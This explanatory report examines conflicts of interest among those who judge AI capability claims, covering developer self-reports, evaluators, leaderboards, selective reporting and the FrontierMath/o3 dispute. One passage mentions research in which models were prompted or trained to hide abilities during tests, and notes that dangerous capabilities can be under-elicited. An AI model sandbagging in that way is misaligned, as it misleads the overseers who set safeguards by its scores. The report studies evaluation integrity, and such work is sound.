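# Conflicts of interest among those who judge AI capability claims

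## Who judges AI capability claims and what they stand to gain

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot yet, do a given thing at a given level. Two examples are "Claude Opus 4.8 solves 69.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill" and "this model cannot yet help a beginner make a biological weapon". Businesses use these claims to choose products, investors use them to choose companies, and developers use them to decide how much protection a new model needs.

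Few of the people who rely on AI capability claims can check them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI capability to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot directly assess. The usual example is a car repair. The buyer has to rely on a judge, which here means whoever decides whether a capability claim counts as true. A stake is anything the judge gains or loses by the verdict, such as money, access, reputation or a future job.

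Those who judge AI capability claims very often have a stake in the outcome. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading developers as still largely controlling what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

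### The decisions behind one score

A score like 69.2% depends on choices made by a series of people. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Each stage involves several decisions, and two honest people could make most of them differently.

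Whoever judges a model's capabilities first chooses which tests to use. A developer can pick from dozens of benchmarks, lead with those its model does well on, and stop reporting others. OpenAI, for example, no longer publishes scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). A developer may have good reasons to drop a test, such as when models score too high for it to distinguish them or its answers leak into training data. A developer can also pay for a test's creation, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

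The next step is setting up the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, goes through the settings one at a time in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Its main example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four common software packages word the test's instructions differently and set the model's randomness to different levels. These differences hardly matter on this test. One model scored between 74% and 80% across settings, which is within the noise for so short a test. The scores that developers publish also match the results of independent runs, so self-published numbers are not always inflated.

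Judges have far more discretion on tests where the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. They must choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and keeps it going. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. On tau-bench, another agent test, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own way of connecting to the model and the industry's standard way. A judge can defend using either a common scaffold or one built around a particular model. A common scaffold makes comparisons between models fair, while one built around a particular model comes closer to showing the best that model can do but risks being tuned to the test.

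Whoever runs a test must also decide how much computing power to allow and how to count technical failures. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark, with six different allowances of computing resources, because a strict memory limit can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477. Its score is 70% if the missing 23 are excluded, 66.8% if they count as failures, and 71.4% if the model would have solved them all. A single judge may also use more than one convention. Epoch AI counted connection errors as wrong answers when it compared companies that host models, but it normally clears such errors before reporting a score on its public results page.

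*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters complicated outside testing of Claude Fable 5. The filters screened each prompt for sensitive subjects, and the system refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers then have to decide whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer, and whether to credit Fable with a score that partly reflects Opus's answers.

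Grading is mechanical when the answer is a letter or a program that can be run against tests. For free-text answers, the judge often uses a second AI model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can change the score substantially.

Next the judge decides what to publish. Testing many versions or runs and publishing only the best score is called best-of-N reporting. Dave and colleagues build a mild form of this into their simulation of the AI market, where they model public reporting by letting a published score rise but never fall. Selective reporting also matters for dangerous skills. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely gave results both before and after the developer had added safeguards. A low score with safeguards in place doesn't show what the model could do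 for someone who got round them.

For some claims, someone must also judge from the test results whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose severe risk and call for stronger protection. This decision has the largest consequences, and no formula settles it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, and most of these policies describe such thresholds. OpenAI once wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes that passage and criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why results that often look strong should count as safe.

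### Four kinds of judge

The most common judge of an AI capability claim is the system's developer. Self-reports, which are results a developer produces and publishes about its own system, have some advantages. The developer has the fullest access to the system, and internal testing is currently more mature than outside testing, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. NTIA also warns that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be.

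A developer gains mostly sales and capital from a good score. Dave and colleagues describe money flowing toward high scorers, which makes high scores worth still more. PitchBook, for example, gave Anthropic 9.0 for "moat durability", or how well a company can hold off competitors, and cited Claude Opus 4.8's lead of 10.6 points over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. A change of scaffold made about as large a difference for GPT-5 on the sister benchmark. A judge's choice of scaffold can therefore move a score by about as much as a lead that investors rely on, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is an artefact. The sums involved have grown since Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company that publishes scores for its own models is now also asking the public to invest in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator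 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the company's slower third quarter partly to a rough patch in the relative quality of its models. This is one writer's interpretation, but a developer would want to prevent it.

Outside evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test a system or review the developer's claims about it. They include nonprofits such as METR, government institutes and commercial firms. They stand to gain future work and continued access to models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who rely on demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments to keep the customer. Evaluators that refuse the companies' money still depend on developers, who decide who may use their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe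 a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Charities provide some alternative funding, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and an evaluator short of money has an incentive to please potential funders.

Evaluators also have more work to compete for than before. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic then made the consulting firm Accenture an evaluation partner. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues, who list these changes, worry that companies are signing agreements with evaluators they chose themselves before anyone has worked out the rules.

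Contest organisers, including those who run olympiads and public leaderboards, set the tasks, decide who may enter, appoint the graders and announce a ranking. They gain prestige, sponsors and entrants, and an organiser who also competes can gain the win. *IBIB* (2026) comes close to that situation. It was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and it ranks eleven systems from other companies, several of them sold by competitors. The team disclosed this, accepted no free credits or early access from any vendor, paid the $245.99 bill for running the models and left out its own internal results. Leaving those out removes the temptation to rank itself first, but the company still has an interest in rivals scoring badly, and readers cannot rerun the tests to check because the questions are private. By contrast, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation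 Program* describes a government agency with no commercial model to sell, which tests other people's models on data the models have never seen.

The last kind of judge is the resolver, the person or body that declares how a forecast question, bet or contract condition came out. The question "Will an AI win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad by the end of the year?" doesn't specify whether the AI must keep to the time limit or whether a human may translate the problems first, so the resolver has to decide. A resolver who has bet on the outcome could win money, and one who made the forecast has a reputation to protect. In a contract, the sums can be enormous, as when Microsoft and OpenAI made terms of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence.

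### Stakes that pull in opposite directions

Developers want high scores in mathematics and programming, but they can have a reason to want low scores on tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A high score on those tests can trigger thresholds in the company's own safety policy, which then requires stronger security and tighter limits on release. These measures take money and time. A company may therefore gain by overstating one of a model's skills while understating another.

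The two kinds of claim also differ in logic, because one honest success shows that a system can do something, while a failure shows only that it did not do it under the conditions the tester set. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore defines a capability evaluation, for safety purposes, as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. The tester specifies the risk, builds a substitute task that resembles it, tries to draw out the model's best performance on that task (elicitation), and extrapolates to the real setting. If the tester makes only a half-hearted effort at elicitation, the bound is invalid, but the report still looks reassuring.

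A poor scaffold or a batch of crashed runs lowers a model's scores, which hurts the developer's marketing but may save it money when the scores appear in its safety report. Such errors can go uncorrected without anyone planning it, because engineers look for bugs when a score disappoints them, and a low score on a dangerous-capability test doesn't disappoint anyone. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies do under-elicit their models' capabilities and share too little for outsiders to tell how badly. A developer could also under-elicit on purpose. Thurnherr and colleagues point to research in which people prompted or trained models to hide specific abilities during tests.

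It isn't always obvious from a judge's job which verdict would benefit them. A developer might profit from sounding dangerous if people take danger as a sign of power, and an evaluator whose grants depend on public concern about AI has some reason to find alarming things. Still, bias can be detected by comparing verdicts across skills where the judge's interests differ. Sloppiness alone wouldn't tend to raise scores on the skills that sell and lower them on the skills that bring restrictions. If verdicts shift with the judge's interests in this way, those interests become a serious possible explanation.

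### Conflict of interest, bias, error and fraud

In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a judge of AI, the primary interest is an accurate verdict and the secondary interest is the judge's stake in the result. The conflict exists whether or not that stake affects the verdict. A developer that grades its own model therefore has a conflict of interest, but saying so is not an accusation. The stake does not have to be financial. The chapter explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and says that money does not necessarily corrupt more than ambition or friendship.

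Bias is a tendency for verdicts to favor one side. A stake in the outcome can cause it, and so can a sincere belief that AI is overhyped. Errors need not favor either side. For example, Epoch AI found that one hosting service was not receiving the instruction that tells a model how hard to think, so three different effort levels performed the same. Fraud is deliberate falsification. An outsider may not be able to tell from a single wrong score whether bias, error or fraud produced it.

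People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that critics should examine their results rather than their finances. The National Academies answer that many of the people affected cannot judge the results, and that those who can may do so only after the harm is done. In AI, the argument for examining only the results has some merit when the model and the test are both public, because anyone with a modest budget can rerun the test. It has very little when the model is unreleased or the questions are secret, as is often the case for the highest-stakes claims.

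Auditors also distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. GAO's *Independence*, part of the standards for US government audits, defines the first as a state in which nothing compromises the auditor's judgment, and the second as the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt it. The US securities regulator likewise wants auditors to be independent "in both fact and appearance" (SEC, 2022). GAO's list of threats to independence includes heavy reliance on one client's fees, unreasonable time limits, and someone else's power to overrule the content of the report. AI evaluators seem to face similar pressures. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting access to details of their models and demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times.

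An evaluator can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or in appearance but not in fact. One on a developer's payroll may judge every result fairly, and one with no financial tie may be hoping for a job there. An outsider can check appearance by reading contracts and funding statements. Checking independence in fact requires comparing the evaluator's verdict with that of a judge who has no stake, with a repeat measurement, or with verdicts on the same performance after the stake has changed. Such comparisons are needed to establish whether a stake changes verdicts, by how much, and what prevents it.

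## How a stake can change a verdict without anyone lying

A verdict can favor the judge's interests even when every number in the report is true and everyone who worked on it is honest. The bias can come from which score people publish, whether they disclose the others, which evaluator they choose, or how they interpret unclear evidence. Each of these biases a verdict only under certain conditions, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

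### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. Test scores are noisy, meaning that the same model would score slightly differently if tested again, so the top-scoring version probably got lucky. Although the published score is real, on average it is too high.

If the noise in test scores follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the tests are independent, the best of N scores exceeds the true level on average by a multiple of s that depends only on N. A table from the University of Washington gives the multiple as 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. With s = 10 rating points, the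 best of ten scores is on average about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. On the usual Elo-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes against the other model. That small difference in quality can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Ten points is a realistic amount of noise. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points if they are the usual 95% intervals. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two intervals overlap and that the 17-point gap is within the expected noise. This is right, since two such scores would differ by 11 points on average. But a developer who publishes the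 better of two scores benefits from this noise.

Arena has a better objection to the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a simulated gain of roughly 100 points for ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points for twenty in another. Arena answers that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies noise of only about 5 points. Four times as many votes would halve both the noise and the gain.

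An independent retest removes the gain on average, provided the new score replaces the old one. If the version that came out 20 points too high gets a fresh set of votes, its earlier luck doesn't carry over, and the new noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But if 3,000 original votes are averaged with 2,000 fresh ones, about 12 of the 20 points remain. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

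The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, and often they aren't. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's case, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between versions with noise, and that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job. If true quality and noise each vary by 10 points, the best of ten versions will score about 22 points above the group's average. Half of that lead is real, so a retest would remove only the other 11 points. A retest on the same kind of question also can't remove what a developer gains by tuning a model to the test, because the tuning would raise the new score too.

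Whether the selection favors high or low scores depends on the stake. A company that prefers a low score on a dangerous skill could publish the lowest of ten results and understate the skill by the same 15 points.

### When silence is not bad news

A reader who knew that the developer had tested ten equally good versions could subtract the 15 points. A well-known argument in economics suggests that sellers will end up revealing such information voluntarily. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached it independently in 1981.

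If many developers' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers who see no score assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 has a reason to publish. Once they do, the developers who stay silent average 25, buyers work this out, and everyone above 25 publishes too. The average of the silent falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. As Harbaugh and To (2005) explain, a seller has to disclose even bad news so that buyers don't suspect something worse.

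Unravelling occurs only when several conditions hold. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two: the market knows that the seller always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that fraud law must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Buyers must also be suspicious enough to draw the inference.

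AI buyers usually don't know which tests a developer has run, so they can't assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad score. Notes from the Kellogg School of Management give a formula for a market in which only some sellers have information. Suppose two of four developers never ran the test, and buyers would expect them to score 60 on average. The other two ran it and scored 80 and 40. The developer that scored 80 publishes. Buyers can't tell the three silent developers apart, so they expect each to score about 53, including the one that scored 40. If buyers thought that nine developers in ten had run the test, they would expect a silent developer to score only about 44.

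Outsiders can learn a fair amount from a developer's silence about a famous benchmark that every competitor reports, but very little from its silence about a private variant, an alternative scaffold or an internal biology test. The number of attempts is especially hard to disclose credibly. A developer that ran a test once can't easily prove that it didn't run it nine more times, so outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that published only its best score.

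Disclosing detailed results from a weapons test might also help someone misuse the model, which gives careful developers a good reason for silence and other developers an excuse. Sellers may also not know what their audience wants to hear, a situation that *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) examines. A high score in hacking could impress an investor and alarm a regulator, so a company that has to speak to both may prefer to say nothing. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, so silence isn't a reliable sign of a low score.

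### Shopping for a judge, and keeping the customer

A developer can choose among judges as well as among scores. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp studied this in 2009 for credit ratings, which are published opinions on how likely a borrower is to default. They assumed that every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast, but that the company selling the investment can see several ratings and choose which to publish. The published ratings will then be too favourable, for the same reason that the best of ten scores is too high. If four evaluators' honest estimates of a model's success rate scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest will be about 5 points too high on average.

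Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but inflated ratings appeared only recently. Skreta and Veldkamp attributed the change to assets becoming more complex. Honest raters disagree more about a complicated asset, and the more ratings differ, the more an issuer gains by shopping for the best one. In AI, evaluators will disagree little about a multiple-choice test and perhaps a great deal about whether a model could help a novice build a weapon. A developer gains nothing by shopping if the evaluators agree, if it must publish every verdict it asked for, or if readers know how many evaluators it consulted and discount the result accordingly.

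Most judges care about being hired, though shopping works even on those who don't. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) includes this motive in its model. An agency sets its fee, privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating, and no issuer pays for a bad one, so the agency earns its fee only when it offers a good one. If it rates a bad-looking investment as good and the investment later defaults, investors discover the misreport and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the loss it expects from damage to its reputation.

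An AI evaluator faces a similar choice, with future work and access in place of the fee. Let V be the value of the relationship with a developer, and d the amount by which a harsh verdict raises the chance of losing it. Let R be the loss of reputation if the public discovers that a mild verdict was wrong, and q the chance of that discovery. A mild verdict is the more profitable one when

d × V > q × R.

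Suppose an evaluator's relationship with a developer is worth $6 million over three years, and a harsh report makes losing it 30 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of a harsh report is then $1.8 million. An undeservedly mild report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $20 million, so its expected cost is $1 million. The evaluator comes out $0.8 million ahead by being mild. If outsiders reran enough of the tests to raise the chance of exposure to 10%, the mild report would cost $2 million, more than an accurate harsh one. A contract that is hard to cancel would also favor accuracy if it cut the added risk of losing the developer to 10 points, because a harsh report would then cost $0.6 million.

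In the credit-rating model, the agency knowingly misreports. An AI evaluator seldom has to, because there are several defensible ways to handle scaffolds, crashed runs and refusals, and it can pick the ones its client prefers. Verdicts can favor developers even if no evaluator does this. If developers keep renewing contracts with evaluators whose honest opinions happen to be mild, those evaluators will have most of the work after a few years.

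Bolton and colleagues find that rating inflation gets worse when more investors take ratings at face value, when failures are rare enough that inflated ratings go unnoticed, and when an issuer brings large or repeated business. They cite a US securities regulator's inquiry into a sample of subprime mortgage deals, in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Frontier AI has even fewer big developers. Their model also shows that two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one, because the second gives issuers another chance to shop for a favorable rating. Adding more AI evaluators may therefore not improve verdicts unless something also stops developers from choosing among their reports.

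Concern for reputation can still outweigh the fear of losing fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among potentially distressed companies, auditors were more likely to give larger clients a going-concern report, which warns that the company may not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had lower accruals, accounting entries that give managers room to adjust profits. If auditors mostly feared losing fees, they should have been most lenient with their biggest clients. But an auditor has more to lose when a big client fails, in lawsuits as well as in reputation, and that risk may have outweighed the fees.

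### Reading unclear evidence

The inequality describes a judge who weighs consequences. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that this description usually doesn't fit auditors, because unconscious bias is far more common than deliberate corruption. People with a stake in a conclusion, including professionals, notice the evidence for it, examine the evidence against it more critically, and sincerely believe they have been fair.

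Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a model's vague answer about a pathogen amounts to meaningful help. An evaluator who hopes it doesn't may see only what a textbook would say, while one who hopes it does may see a step that a novice would have missed. Both readings are defensible, and either evaluator can sign the report without suppressing a doubt.

Moore and colleagues describe two features of auditing that make this worse. First, people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve accounts that the client has prepared. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's safety report is in the same position, while evaluators who run their own tests are less exposed to this bias. Second, small concessions build on each other. An auditor might let a borderline practice pass one year, allow slightly more the next to avoid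 contradicting the earlier decision, and within a few years be helping the client cover things up. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of the energy company Enron.

Motivated judgement requires ambiguous evidence and a judge who knows which answer is welcome. It has little effect on the result of a multiple-choice test with a fixed key or a proof that a computer checks line by line. It also fails when the judge can't tell whose result they are judging.

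Deliberate calculation explains some of the auditing record better than self-deception does. US regulators found that Andersen had conspired with Waste Management to hide accurate accounting data. At Enron, Andersen's top management overruled recommendations from the firm's own internal standards group, so people at the firm had noticed the problem. Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence on whether hiring and firing harms audit quality is only indirect, and that researchers disagree about the effect of consulting fees. Their theory is also hard to test from documents, because neither unconscious bias nor honest judgment leaves incriminating emails.

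*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's affiliation with an interested party affected even their private judgements, which they had clear incentives to make objectively. A purely strategic judge would have slanted only the public statement. This is good evidence that motivated judgement exists, but not that it explains most bad audits. Motivated judgement and competition between firms could also both contribute, since each auditor may feel fair while competition rewards the firms whose routines please clients.

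### Penalties, disclosure and who pays

The two accounts lead to different expectations about reform. If judges calculate, a large enough penalty can deter them by raising R, and a better chance of detection can deter them by raising q. In the invented example, a fine that doubled the loss from exposure would have the same effect as doubling the chance of exposure. If judges deceive themselves, they won't expect a penalty for something they don't believe they are doing. Moore and colleagues accept penalties as a first step but expect more from quick, close scrutiny by people whom the judge respects and whose views the judge can't guess. Penalties might still help indirectly, if fear of them leads a firm to set up that kind of review.

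Disclosure can mean publishing the stake or publishing all the results. Telling readers who paid the evaluator should help if the judge is strategic, because a flattering verdict is worth less when suspicious readers discount it. If the judgement is motivated, the verdict stays biased after disclosure, and readers have to guess how much to discount it. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure made some advisers more willing to give biased advice. Publishing every result removes the gain from best-of-N reporting and judge shopping, whatever the judge's psychology, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the results share.

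On the strategic account, changing who pays matters only if payment no longer depends on the verdict, and that can be achieved while the developer still pays. Bolton and colleagues show that agencies in their model have no reason to inflate ratings if issuers pay before seeing them. They also call for mandatory publication of every rating, because issuers can still shop for a favorable one. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, which makes oversight of its methods more important.

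Moore and colleagues propose that a company's board, through its audit committee, hire an auditor for a fixed term of perhaps five years and then switch to a different firm. The company could not dismiss the auditor during the term. Auditors could not sell the client other services or take jobs there, and they would make their own assessments instead of approving the client's. Critics of compulsory rotation reply that a new auditor knows the client less well, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Moore and colleagues expect rotation to make auditors guard their reputations more carefully because they will need new clients, but that depends on whether those clients want accurate auditors or lenient ones.

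The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure themselves against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, and that the insurers hire the auditors. An insurer that must pay for mistakes wants to find them, and investors could judge from its premium how much it trusts the accounts. The insurer would also have a stake, which would probably make it too cautious.

For AI, the two accounts differ most over an embedded evaluator paid by a charity. On the strategic account, the charity's funding removes most of the problem, provided the developer can't end the evaluator's access after a harsh report. On the psychological account, an evaluator who works beside the developer's staff every day, likes them and may want to join them one day could still favor them.

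## Benchmark scores: developers' own results, outside reruns and leaderboards

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test that it had paid for. The test consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research group that wrote it, later described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of questions whose answers Epoch AI keeps back. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI could study problems that its competitors couldn't see.

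Few people knew this at the time. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of its own announcement in December. Epoch AI then named its sponsor but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them never learned this. Epoch AI has since admitted that it communicated badly and promised to disclose such terms from the start.

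Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and OpenAI has said that FrontierMath data did not guide the development of the model it announced. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. A ban on training also wouldn't stop a company from testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever design choices raised the score.

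### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in a livestream that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, while every other available model solved less than 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes his qualification that o3 had reached this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let it use a great deal of computing power on each problem. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*.

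The gap was 15 points, and chance alone would rarely produce one of more than about 7 between two runs of this size. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3, a pre-release model, in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible causes. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power, and it ran an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI later used 290.

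The change of problems can't explain most of the gap. The released o3 solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29. If the 290 include all of the older 180, and all 29 solved problems were among those, o3 would have solved 16% of the older set, still 9 points below OpenAI's figure. The rest of the gap must come from the model version, the scaffold, the computing power or something improper. To separate these, someone would have to run the December version with the settings Epoch AI used in April, and only OpenAI can supply that version.

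OpenAI's stake could have affected the headline score without any cheating, because the company chose which configuration to announce and had a commercial reason to choose the best one. Chen mentioned the computing power, so the claim was accurate as he stated it. But a customer who remembered "25%" and bought access to o3 four months later got a model that solved about 10% of the problems in an outside test.

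### Did access to the answers help?

The holdout set allows a partial test of whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI originally planned a set of 50 problems and would have given OpenAI the statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Only a week earlier, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had promised a test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Romer's objection was reasonable, because a company that has the statements can pay mathematicians to solve the problems or train its model on similar ones.

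Tier 4, a later and harder set, answers the objection better. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and has neither the statements nor the solutions of the other 20. In the original set, Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report how two OpenAI models did on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI can see and on those it can't.

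| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If access inflated the scores, the models should do better on the problems that OpenAI can see. On Tier 4, they did much worse on those problems. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on them, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 problems held out, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent with both no advantage and a 20-point advantage.

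The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. The Tier 4 results suggest they aren't, because keeping a problem secret doesn't make it easier. Models from OpenAI's competitors, which have seen neither group, could serve as a control. If a competitor's model also scores 30 points higher on the held-out part of Tier 4, OpenAI's access has made no visible difference. If it scores 50 points higher, OpenAI's scores on the problems it can see are probably about 20 points too high.

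These tests are evidence against large inflation in OpenAI's recent scores on the hardest problems. They don't settle whether access helped o3, because they cover models released much later.

Errors in the problems may have distorted FrontierMath scores more than anyone's conflict of interest did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of these errors may not have changed a grade, but older scores, including both of o3's, come from a test with many faulty questions. The errors could help show whether a model benefited from access to the answers. Where the answer key was wrong, a model that had memorised it would tend to repeat the wrong answer, unlike one that had solved the problem.

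Epoch AI has also taken money from xAI, another company whose models it tests. xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, while Epoch AI kept the right to publish any result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, where connection errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts. Because Epoch AI was short of time, it sent those attempts straight to scoring, which generally meant marking them wrong. It gave two of Google's Gemini models at least ten retries before doing the same. In this one case, the paying customer got the harsher rule, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the fee had biased the evaluation.

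### How far self-reports exceed outside reruns

The o3 dispute became famous because the gap was large, so it isn't evidence of how large gaps usually are. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with the scores that eight developers had published for one model each. No published score differed significantly from Epoch AI's. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch AI's by 2.8 points, the most of any model. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare.

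Each rerun has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a developer could add 3 points to its score and still pass the check. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers did report themselves, six are higher than the rerun, and the average excess is 1.1 points. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Either way it is small, but a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key gives a developer little to adjust.

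A broader comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a bigger gap. Sam Donahue, a fellow in an AI safety research programme, matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 194 matched pairs from 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

Much of this difference may not come from dishonesty. Developers often use a scaffold built around their own model, while outside testers usually use a common one. SPAR's *Methodology* describes checks on whether the two set-ups matched, but where documentation was missing, a language model had to judge. Such documentation is usually missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of how people report benchmark results, found that 98% of 5,079 published results on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro lacked at least one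 detail needed to reproduce them.

Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models and arbitrary rules for excluding outliers. Some large gaps also pull up the average. The methodology page gives an example in which the developer's score was 0.2 points higher and describes it as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

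Selective publication could also produce part of the gap, since lucky scores tend to fall on a rerun, and that part does reflect the developer's stake. But the comparison misses any inflation from training on the test questions, because that raises both scores. The effect of the stake could therefore be larger or smaller than five points.

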